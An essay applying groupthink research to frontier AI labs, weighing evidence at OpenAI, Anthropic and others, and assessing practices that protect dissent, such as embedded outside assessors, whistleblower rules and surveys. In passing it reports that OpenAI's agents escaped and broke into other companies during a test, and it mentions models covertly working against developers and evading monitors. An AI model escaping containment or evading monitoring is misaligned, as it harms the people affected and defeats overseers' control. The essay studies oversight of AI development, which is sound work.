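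Anthropic's objection is reasonable if its rivals are only months behind. But it rests on the assumption that a lone halt would change only the order of the race. One junior researcher's resignation led senators to discuss extinction within days, and the leading company stopping its training runs would be far bigger news. Nobody knows whether governments would respond, because no frontier lab has tried it.

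A lab's culture can make stopping seem unreasonable without punishing anyone who proposes it. At a lab where people fear China, an engineer who proposes stopping will immediately have to explain what happens if China doesn't, while one who proposes training the next model may never have to explain what happens if alignment remains unsolved. Both questions are fair, but if only the first comes up at every meeting, employees will learn that only the proposal to stop needs defending.

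The argument about careless rivals is also unusually hard to overturn with bad news. If an employee learns that AI is more dangerous than she thought, she has more reason to fear a careless rival, and so more reason to keep her own lab ahead. The argument fails only if she doubts that her lab would handle the danger much better than a rival would. Hubinger's reply gives her some reason for doubt, because if nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, it may matter much less which company builds it first.

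## Does the evidence fit the theory of groupthink?

Irving Janis, the Yale psychologist who popularized the term "groupthink" in the early 1970s, used it for something more specific and much harder to prove than the excessive agreement people usually mean when they accuse a lab of it. The argument about careless rivals, which bad news strengthens, resembles the reasoning he described, but he would not have accepted one suspicious argument as proof of groupthink.

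### Janis's theory

Janis started from American policy disasters. In 1941 the navy's commanders at Pearl Harbor concentrated on training despite warnings of a possible Japanese attack. President Truman's advisers escalated the Korean War by crossing into the North, Kennedy's advisers approved the landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, and Johnson's advisers kept expanding the war in Vietnam. Janis compared these with two decisions he admired, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Esser notes that Janis later added the Watergate cover-up and considered it his best example.

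Janis concluded that a drive for agreement had overridden judgment in the groups that failed. He saw this drive as a way of coping with stress, in which people who face a frightening decision reassure one another and stop looking for problems.

He thought this could happen only in a cohesive group, one whose members valued belonging to it, but that cohesion was not enough. The organisation also had to have faults, such as isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a solution, no methodical way of making decisions, or members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress added to the risk, especially when an outside threat left little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. Recent failures, very difficult tasks and choices with no morally acceptable option also added to it.

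Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, gives the eight symptoms that Janis listed in 1982:

- **Illusion of invulnerability:** members feel safe and take large risks.
- **Belief in the group's morality:** they assume they are in the right and ignore the consequences of what they do.
- **Collective rationalization:** they explain warnings away. Officers at Pearl Harbor reasoned that Japan would not dare attack because it would lose the war that followed.
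- **Stereotyped opponents:** they think of rivals as weak, stupid or evil. Kennedy's advisers underestimated Castro's army and air force.
- **Self-censorship:** members play down their own doubts, as the historian Arthur Schlesinger did before the Bay of Pigs.
- **Illusion of unanimity:** they take silence for agreement.
- **Pressure on dissenters:** they treat objections as disloyalty.
- **Mindguards:** some members take it upon themselves to keep unwelcome information from the group.

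Janis expected such a group to make decisions badly in seven ways. It considers too few options and too few of its objectives, doesn't examine the risks of its preferred plan, and doesn't reconsider options it has rejected. It also gathers little information, favours information that supports the plan, and makes no backup plan.

### Agreement without groupthink

Suppose two launch committees vote unanimously to release a model. The first spent a week looking for reasons not to, heard from outside testers and wrote down what it would do if the model misbehaved. The second took twenty minutes because everyone knew what the chief executive wanted. Only the second committee's process resembles the groupthink Janis described, so a unanimous vote alone does not establish groupthink.

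Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes a 1989 passage in which Janis wrote that it "does not suffice" to find a few of the symptoms. An analyst had to find practically all of them, along with the conditions that cause them and the faulty decision making that follows. Most people who use the word today don't check for all of this. Aldag, who has criticised the theory for decades, doesn't object to using the word to mean only that a group tried too hard to agree, but points out that psychologists knew about that danger long before Janis.

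The same people can decide badly and then well within a few days. When the psychologist Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989, he divided the Cuban missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink. They then argued at length about what form it should take and chose a naval blockade. Janis used this second decision as his model of a careful one.

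A group can also meet most of Janis's conditions and show none of the symptoms of groupthink. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found five of the seven conditions but no symptoms in the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean on drug charges. They attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical procedure.

### How the theory has fared

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, carried out the most rigorous test on historical cases. According to Esser, they used histories of ten decisions to describe each group's behavior using a standard set of statements, then compared these descriptions with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision making. The results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. Tetlock and colleagues also classified the British cabinet's appeasement of Hitler as groupthink, but not two American rescue missions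 that Janis had suspected were examples of it.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's chain. Faults in a group's structure and procedure were strongly linked to the drive for agreement, that drive to the symptoms, and the symptoms to poor decision making. Cohesion and stress mattered little. But ten cases are very few for this kind of statistics, and the historians already knew which decisions had ended badly.

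Hindsight is an even bigger problem in studies of single disasters. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official report on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Twice as many pointed to groupthink as pointed away from it, and the ratio rose in the 24 hours before the launch. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison group, and Aldag and Fuller objected that the rise might only show people settling on a decision. A company's emails the night before any product launch might look similar.

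In laboratory experiments, directive leaders usually narrowed the discussion, as Janis predicted. Three of the four studies of decision procedures that Esser reviewed also supported him. The evidence on cohesion is much weaker. Carrie Leana found more self-censorship in the less cohesive groups, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A 1994 analysis of nine experiments found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion may harm decisions in large groups whose members are held together by liking one another. *In no uncertain terms* reported more recent experiments in which cohesion also made no difference when uncertainty was low. That finding is less reassuring for people trying to predict what an AI system will do in 2028, because they face high uncertainty.

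Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, none of which supported the full sequence from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. Researchers also disagreed about what the theory predicts. On a strict reading, groupthink occurs only when every condition is present, while on an additive reading it gets worse as conditions accumulate. No published study supported either reading. The evidence fitted better with a third reading, in which the result depends on the particular combination of conditions, but this reading is so loose that it is hard to refute.

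In the most ambitious experiment, in 2000, Won-Woo Park put 256 students into groups of four for a 50-minute role play and tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag reports that two held up and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", which seems too favorable to the theory given these results. Still, the students knew their choice had no real consequences, so the experiment left out much of the stress that Janis thought important.

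In 2005, Robert Baron concluded that the evidence "has largely failed to support the formulation's more ambitious and controversial predictions", as Rose quotes him, but he thought the symptoms of groupthink were real and far more common than Janis had realised. He thought they appeared when people identified with a group, knew what it expected and doubted their own ability to judge. Lab employees trying to predict catastrophe could easily meet all three conditions.

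If Baron is right, finding a few symptoms of groupthink at a lab is only weak evidence that the lab decides badly. Suppose 80 percent of groups that decide badly pressure dissenters, and so do 60 percent of groups that decide well. An observer who starts out thinking a group is equally likely to decide well or badly, and then finds such pressure, should be only 57 percent confident that it decides badly.

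### Five people or five thousand

Janis studied small groups around a leader, and even in those it was hard to say who belonged. Another psychologist, Bertram Raven, analysed Watergate as the work of 12 people who were loyal to Nixon but did not much like one another. Janis replied that the real group was five people, and that they were cohesive.

The few people at a lab who decide whether to train or release a model rarely publish their discussions, and most of the public evidence concerns the lab's thousands of other employees. If engineers argue freely while executives reassure one another, a survey of the engineers will miss the problem. Executives could also debate every option while staff repeat slogans.

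In OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, the evidence for groupthink depends on which group is examined. The directors who dismissed Sam Altman resembled the groups Janis studied more closely than the staff did, although critics of the staff can point to more than 700 signatures collected within days. A handful of directors made the decision in secret, explained almost nothing and apparently had no workable plan for a staff revolt. They included the board members most concerned about safety, so anyone who applies Janis's list only to people who play down risk is using it selectively.

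The labs meet some of Janis's conditions. They keep secrets, recruit people with similar interests, and work under the threat that a competitor will get ahead. But the DeLorean jury shows that such conditions don't always lead to groupthink.

### The symptoms at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table below covers the two labs whose internal arguments have become public in some detail. The last column rates confidence that each symptom has been strong enough to affect decisions about risk.

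| Symptom | Evidence for | Evidence against | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | OpenAI began training a more powerful model about five weeks after disclosing that its agents had escaped | Both chief executives describe severe danger; OpenAI paused training in July 2026 and later shelved a launch | Low at both |
| Belief in the group's morality | Jacob Coxon said that Anthropic's staff thought nobody else would act responsibly | A serving Anthropic employee called the industry's course "insane and suicidal"; others resigned over their doubts | Moderate at Anthropic, low at OpenAI |
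| Collective rationalization | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competitors it had known about all along | The argument about rivals may be correct; OpenAI slowed a model that reached its own danger threshold | Moderate at Anthropic, low at OpenAI |
| Stereotyped rivals | Coxon described what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China | Staff of rival labs signed the same petition; safety researchers move between companies | Low to moderate at Anthropic, low at OpenAI |
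| Self-censorship | Former staff described a chilling effect on research at OpenAI; some petition signers at both labs hid their names | On the petition's first day, 405 Anthropic and 272 OpenAI employees signed openly | Moderate at OpenAI, low at Anthropic |
| Illusion of unanimity | Over 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, and one employee said many had felt pressured | In 2026, staff at both labs argued over whether to train new models at all | Moderate at OpenAI in 2023, low at both since |
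| Pressure on dissenters | OpenAI's old exit agreements threatened people's equity; it has dismissed several safety researchers in disputed circumstances | Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after saying it had no plan for superintelligence; OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising concerns | Moderate at OpenAI, low at Anthropic |
| Mindguards | OpenAI limited what each team could read | Secrecy rules mostly keep information from competitors and the public, not from leaders; both labs have brought in outside evaluators | Low at both |

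Neither company comes close to showing practically all the symptoms, as Janis required, and their moderate ratings are for different symptoms. The evidence about OpenAI mostly concerns people who felt unable to speak, while the evidence about Anthropic concerns a shared justification that people discuss quite openly. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams*, a study of staff who care for sick newborns, points out that nobody has shown groupthink to be a single underlying condition. People at a company can punish critics without feeling invulnerable, or feel morally superior and still argue with each other.

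Feeling morally superior may not be a bad sign. Jin Nam Choi and Myung Un Kim surveyed teams that had been through crises in 30 organisations, and found that teams that believed more strongly in their own morality tended to feel less pressure to agree and to perform better. People who care about a group may be more willing to criticise it. Korbak and colleagues, whom OpenAI had just fired, criticised their dismissal in a letter that also said OpenAI "is not a normal company" and that they were immensely proud to have worked there.

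Better data from inside the labs would help, but less than one might hope. Most of the symptoms are private thoughts, which outsiders can't observe. Esser also describes a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each symptom. Answers to questions about the same symptom should rise and fall together, which researchers score from 0 to 1. The scores for this questionnaire ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, so it barely measured some of the symptoms.

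### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At least some Google DeepMind employees dissent openly. In 2024, for example, nearly 200 signed a letter against military contracts. Very little is public about how the company's leaders discuss catastrophic risk among themselves. A calm public tone could reflect careful procedure, complacency or skilled public relations.

Mark Zuckerberg has made his low opinion of AI doom very clear, so Meta has a leader who favours one answer, which is the condition for groupthink with the best support in research. But Yann LeCun publicly disagreed with Meta's technical strategy for years, and 51 employees openly signed the 2026 petition on the first day. These facts don't show what happened in the meetings that mattered, but they make it hard to believe that everyone at Meta thought they all agreed.

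The accusations against xAI are the most serious. Its founder allegedly regarded safety as censorship, and an engineer says the company fired him for his concerns. But if the accusations are true, groupthink may be the wrong explanation. Employees can do what a powerful owner wants because they fear losing their jobs, without sharing any illusions about the company.

### Too much alarm or too little

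Critics disagree about whether the labs exaggerate or understate the risks of AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li think the talk of doom is overblown, and Karen Hao finds the effective altruists around OpenAI cultlike. These critics think lab employees have frightened one another, or flattered themselves, into believing that their software could end the world.

Other critics think the labs minimise the danger. Jan Leike said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, and David Robinson thought it took too little care between launches. Employees of two companies told a reporter in November 2026 that their executives were out of touch with the risks. These critics have usually worked inside a lab and seen things that Ng and Li have not. They have also spent years among people who worry about AI, and their opponents consider this the problem.

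Janis's list of symptoms fits complacency better than pessimism, since the first symptom is an illusion of invulnerability. But later researchers included pessimistic groups too. Esser describes Paul 't Hart's distinction between groups that are too optimistic about a great opportunity and groups that expect failure and avoid facing it. Rose mentions a Swedish team that proposed "bipolar groupthink", with an omnipotent form like Janis's and a depressive one. A depressive safety team might dismiss every reassuring test because it is already convinced that the next model will be worse.

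A lab could make both mistakes at once. Its staff might exaggerate how dangerous AI is in general and underestimate how dangerous their own company is, because they see themselves as the people trying to prevent the disaster. Their conclusion that they must build AI quickly but carefully would then rest on two errors.

Past forecasts are the best available check on whether labs overestimate or underestimate risk. By the time OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, it had seen no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared. This suggests it was too alarmed, unless delaying the release helped prevent misuse. In 2026, its agents broke into other companies during a test it had thought was secure, which suggests it was not alarmed enough. If labs asked their teams to write down what they expected each new model to do, outsiders could see which mistake was more common, though nobody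 could confirm a forecast of extinction.

### Four simpler explanations

Agreement can make a group's judgment unreliable even if nobody pressures anyone. *Making better decisions in groups* gives two causes. Members may be too similar because they have had the same experiences or seen the same evidence, or they may start out different and adapt to one another. Either way, their errors become correlated, so pooling their opinions helps less. If each pair of people's errors has a correlation of r, averaging n people's estimates is only as accurate as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging ten colleagues' estimates is about as accurate as averaging 3.6 independent ones, and averaging a thousand is only about as accurate as averaging five.

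If a lab turned out to be badly wrong about risk, that would not prove groupthink, because shared evidence, hiring, incentives or fear could each produce the same error. Telling the causes apart requires more specific observations.

Employees of an AI lab may agree about risk because they have seen the same evidence, rather than because of groupthink. A lab could check this by showing its unreleased test results to qualified people who have never worked at an AI lab. If they reached similar estimates of the danger, the results would be enough to explain why employees agree. If groupthink were at work, the newcomers should raise risks and options that employees had stopped discussing. The gap that Field and colleagues found between lab researchers and academics can't settle the question, because the two groups differ in both what they have seen and whom they work with. Events in the summer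 of 2026 favour the shared-evidence explanation. After OpenAI's agents escaped, people at several companies became more alarmed and Altman changed his position, whereas the groups Janis studied explained such warnings away.

If recruits already held the company's views when they accepted the job, their colleagues didn't create those views. But hiring and groupthink could both be involved, because Janis thought that groupthink was more likely among similar people. To test whether like-minded people still examine the alternatives, each member could privately list the options and main risks before a launch meeting. A group formed by hiring alone would have short, similar lists. In groupthink the lists would be longer, but much of what people had written would never come up in the meeting. Matie Flowers used a similar measure in her experiment on directive leaders.

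Employees who own valuable shares have a reason to believe that their company should keep going. Researchers could test whether this affects their views by comparing employees shortly before and after a large block of their shares vests. The vesting date depends mostly on when someone was hired, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If those whose shares had just vested were much readier to support a halt, money would explain a good deal of the reluctance to stop, since Janis's theory doesn't predict such a difference. Comparing employees who have sold their shares with those who haven't would be less useful, because worried employees may sell sooner.

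Employees may keep quiet about their doubts out of fear rather than groupthink. An anonymous survey can reveal whether people privately disagree with what they say at work, but private disagreement alone would not rule out groupthink. McCauley concluded that in two of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members went along in public without being convinced. Frightened employees should speak up once their jobs and shares are safe, while people who keep quiet to preserve harmony, or because they admire the leader, should mostly stay quiet. OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to stop threatening former employees' equity partly tests this. Several former employees criticised the company under their own names the next month, although one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign its exit agreement. The four current employees who joined them could still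 lose their jobs, and all four withheld their names.

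## Practices meant to protect dissent, and whether they work

A lab that wants to hear objections needs to know why people withhold them. An anonymous hotline may help an engineer who fears losing her shares, but it does little for one who doesn't want to spoil a friendly meeting, or who expects her managers to thank her for the objection and launch the model anyway.

### Appointed critics and sincere ones

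A group can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against its plan. Colleagues can't easily treat an assigned objection as disloyalty, and the group hears at least one case against the plan. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on this technique and found that people who received a plan with a devil's advocate's critique generally made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation.

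In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when members knew that the advocate believed the position. So an appointed critic seems to be better than none but worse than a sincere one. Colleagues may discount what someone says as part of an assignment, whereas a person who objects uninvited is visibly taking a risk.

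A lab could use this finding by asking an employee who already opposes a launch to present the case against it. But this only works if someone has already admitted to opposing the launch, so the better technique depends on some of the openness it is supposed to create.

A critic's sincerity isn't enough either. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from engineering disasters, argues that a critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Before the Challenger disaster, a few engineers sincerely and repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but NASA launched anyway.

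In a premortem, which Kroll and colleagues also recommend, a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. Before a release, a manager might ask everyone to suppose that it is next December and the model has caused a disaster. Because everyone has been asked to find problems, raising a doubt contributes to the task and doesn't make anyone stand out as disloyal. Kroll and colleagues cite no trial showing that premortems prevent accidents, and a team that holds one before every release may write the same list each time.

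### Speaking order and written estimates

When a leader speaks last, other people have to give their views without knowing what the leader thinks. British naval courts martial long had the most junior officer vote first for the same reason. The experiments on directive leaders support this practice, since groups discussed fewer solutions when the leader stated a preference first.

The method works best on narrow questions, such as whether to repeat a test. On larger questions, the leader of a frontier lab has often already stated an opinion. An Anthropic employee who read in January 2026 that Dario Amodei thought stopping was unrealistic knows his opinion even if he stays quiet in a meeting. Staff may also treat the discussion as a formality and wait for the leader to end it.

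Written estimates address both copying and the fear of disagreeing openly. Before a meeting, each member of a launch committee writes down the chance that the model will cause a serious incident within six months, and someone displays the figures without names. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a version called the Delphi method in the 1950s, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students conformed much less when they wrote down their own judgment first, but they also signed it, so the result is better evidence for writing estimates first than for keeping them anonymous.

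Suppose seven committee members write 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 percent. The median is 2 percent, and a committee that looks only at the median will launch. The person who wrote 40 may be nervous by temperament, or may be the only one who has read a certain test result. To find out which, the committee has to ask for reasons, and in a group of seven the details will probably reveal who wrote them.

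### Hotlines and promises

Company policies address the fear of punishment more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 AI companies' published rules for managing catastrophic risk. It scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

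Anthropic scored 90 percent on speak-up culture. It had promised to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, and to protect them from retaliation. Staff could report that officer's own conduct to the board. Anthropic was also the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI scored 25 percent because it had a whistleblower policy but its framework didn't promise protection from retaliation.

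Anthropic scored lower on risk culture, which concerns whether staff treat risk as part of their daily work. It got 50 percent, for compulsory information security training. The chipmaker NVIDIA got 75 percent, for measures such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs.

These grades all assess written commitments, not conduct. xAI scored 75 percent on speak-up culture, despite Devin Kim's lawsuit. OpenAI scored poorly, yet even the researchers it fired in October 2026 described open disagreement there as normal before their dismissal. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. They also graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

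Each promise also has gaps even if the company keeps it. Anthropic's anonymous channel is for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report. Anonymity also offers little protection when few people have the information. If only four people saw a worrying test result, whoever receives a report about it can narrow the source to those four. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and launch decisions, so an employee may be complaining to the person who approved the decision.

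A promise not to retaliate is hard to enforce because whether a dismissal breaks it depends on the employer's motive, which OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed dispute. A company could make its promise more credible by letting someone outside management review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a concern.

Limits on non-disparagement clauses remove the threat that people leaving OpenAI once faced. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained such clauses, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. But confidentiality rules still apply.

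None of these policies helps an employee who thinks speaking up is futile. Stelling and colleagues scored companies separately on whether anyone has the job of challenging management. Anthropic got only 25 percent, because it asked for feedback at its own discretion and had no standing body to challenge management. Its written policies protected employees who spoke up much better than they guaranteed them an answer. OpenAI got 50 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, though the company's leaders can make decisions without the group.

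### Assessors inside the labs

When a company gives an outside assessor access to the same evidence as employees, the assessor can publish a conclusion without anyone having to break a confidentiality agreement.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

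Three weeks later, METR published its first report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how much of the evidence is hidden, but they have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

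OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is sending six people for four months.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
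- **Transluce** is checking how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in the company's offices.
- **Goodfire** is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication and redact confidential information. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that its terms don't let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. This is progress, since none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded had promised to let outsiders publish without interference.

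The rules on conversations between Apollo and OpenAI's staff matter more to a worried employee. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to the assessors. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

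Suppose an engineer who isn't on the approved list wants to tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. OpenAI will learn that someone has approached the assessors, and will probably learn who it was. Apollo may then find the monitoring gap in the records it can see, or ask OpenAI to confirm her account. The rule protects the company from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also prevents the engineer from using the assessors as a confidential channel.

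In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it plainly falls short of Altman's promise.

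### Could assessors absorb the host's views?

Outsiders who spend months in a lab may start to think like its staff. Some of that would be reasonable, because they see evidence the public lacks. But they may also be influenced by eating lunch with the people they assess and needing the company's goodwill to stay.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. He argues that under the standards that apply to accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Anthropic can also revoke METR's access at any time.

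Amodei has cited banking as a precedent, since some bank supervisors work alongside the staff they supervise, but this arrangement has not always kept supervisors independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its own failings as a supervisor. His 2009 report described a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee told him they had seen it set in within three weeks of starting the job.

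METR published a partial disagreement with Anthropic three weeks after the company announced the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a modestly good sign, because deference could still develop over a year, and METR's staff may have agreed with Anthropic's staff on many things before they moved in.

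An assessor who absorbed Anthropic's views could become more alarmed rather than more complacent, because some of the company's senior safety staff are more frightened than most outsiders.

METR could test for such effects by asking each of the six to estimate the risk on arrival and again after six months, and asking a few colleagues who saw the same documents but worked elsewhere to do the same. If both groups' estimates changed equally, the documents would probably explain the change. If only the people in Anthropic's offices moved towards its staff's opinions, the company's social life would be a likelier cause. With so few people, only a large difference between the groups would be informative.

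Auditors in other industries have rules to limit this problem. Miles Brundage, who used to run OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and a large group of co-authors propose some for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Auditors would disclose financial relationships and wait before taking a job at a lab, and people leaving labs would face a similar wait before becoming auditors. The paper also proposes ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, so the proposal would create business for their employers, but it would also restrict them.

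OpenAI's rules for the assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules matter because an assessor may hope to join or sell to the company it examines. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### What California's law covers

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has given some employees protection that doesn't depend on a company's promise. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53 itself. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send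 monthly updates to people who use it.

An employee can contest a company's motive for dismissing her more easily under the law than under a company promise. If she shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify, though an older California law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct. SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, or disclosures to journalists or to an outside evaluator such as METR. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks her company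 is moving too fast may have no specific danger or violation to report.

Companies also partly decide what counts as a violation. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but that it remains unclear what legally counts as a violation. Precise promises give staff more breaches to report than vague ones do, so companies have an incentive to be vague.

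### A representative for staff

Elected representatives could spare employees from having to object alone. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that lab employees press for a representative on the board or a works council, an elected body that advises management. The essay argues that hard-to-replace researchers have the bargaining power to win such changes, and that they may care more about risk than executives do and be more willing to make sacrifices.

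A representative can raise a concern without saying whose it is, and has a formal right to a hearing. The essay also answers the worry that sharing power would slow a company down. Some evidence from Germany, where many companies have workers on their supervisory boards, supports its answer. In a 2021 study, the economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that such seats did not reduce investment and may have increased it. But they studied wages and capital, not whether workers' representatives prevented accidents.

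Electing an employee representative to the board might not protect dissent about safety. Elections give the typical employee more influence, which helps worried employees only if there are many of them. At OpenAI in November 2023, an elected representative would probably have sided with the staff who wanted Altman back, against the directors most concerned about safety. A representative would also owe the company confidentiality, and might be unable to tell voters why the board had rejected their concern.

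### Culture as a component

A company could adopt all of these practices and still not hear bad news in time. In July 2026, Kroll and colleagues warned against treating safety culture as a part that engineers can install, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey's observation that engineers often think of culture as an operating system. In their view, culture determines which actions seem legitimate. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will hold only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger disaster.

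Their most practical example comes from engineers who keep large websites running. A team decides in advance how much downtime it will tolerate. If the target is 99.9 percent availability, the allowance is about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once outages have used it up, the team can hold back new features. An engineer who wants a delay can then point to a number her managers have already accepted. Leaders can usually override the limit, but doing so damages their reputation, and they have to review the decision afterwards.

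Labs can't copy this directly, because it relies on websites failing often enough to count the minutes of downtime, and nobody can budget for catastrophes. A lab would have to count warning signs instead, such as the number of times a model evaded a monitor, and agree before testing how many would stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues would probably dislike some uses of their argument, since they think concern about existential risk distracts people from the harms of real systems. But agreeing in advance which warnings will stop a launch makes sense for either kind of danger.

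### What staff surveys could measure

Repeated surveys could show whether any of this changes what employees do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and assess safety culture periodically. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's framework mentions the possibility of asking employees for their views on future developments in AI. But a company that runs its own survey chooses the questions, and nervous employees may not believe that their answers are anonymous. An independent organisation could ask the same questions every quarter and publish the answers with the response rate.

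The most useful survey questions would be about recent behaviour. Suppose that in June, 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees say they had a serious safety concern in the past three months, and 120 of them say they raised it. In December, after a disputed dismissal, 200 again report a concern, but only 80 say they raised it. If the lab counted only the complaints it received, it would see them fall by a third and might call that progress. The survey would show that just as many employees had concerns, but the share who raised them had fallen from 60 to 40 percent.

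The same questions could show whether people became more candid after outside assessors arrived, and whether only some teams stayed silent. Asking people again after they left would help to show whether worry had really fallen or the most worried people had left, though no survey could show whether the concerns were correct.

Employees who distrust even an independent survey could answer using a method called randomised response. Asked whether they have ever hidden a safety concern, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then treat a "yes" as an admission. If 60 percent of 2,000 employees answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20 percent of staff have hidden a concern. The margin of error on that estimate is roughly 4 points,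 compared with 2 for a direct question. For a safety team of 20 people it would be more than 40 points, which is too wide to be useful, so the team would have to answer directly and trust whoever ran the survey.
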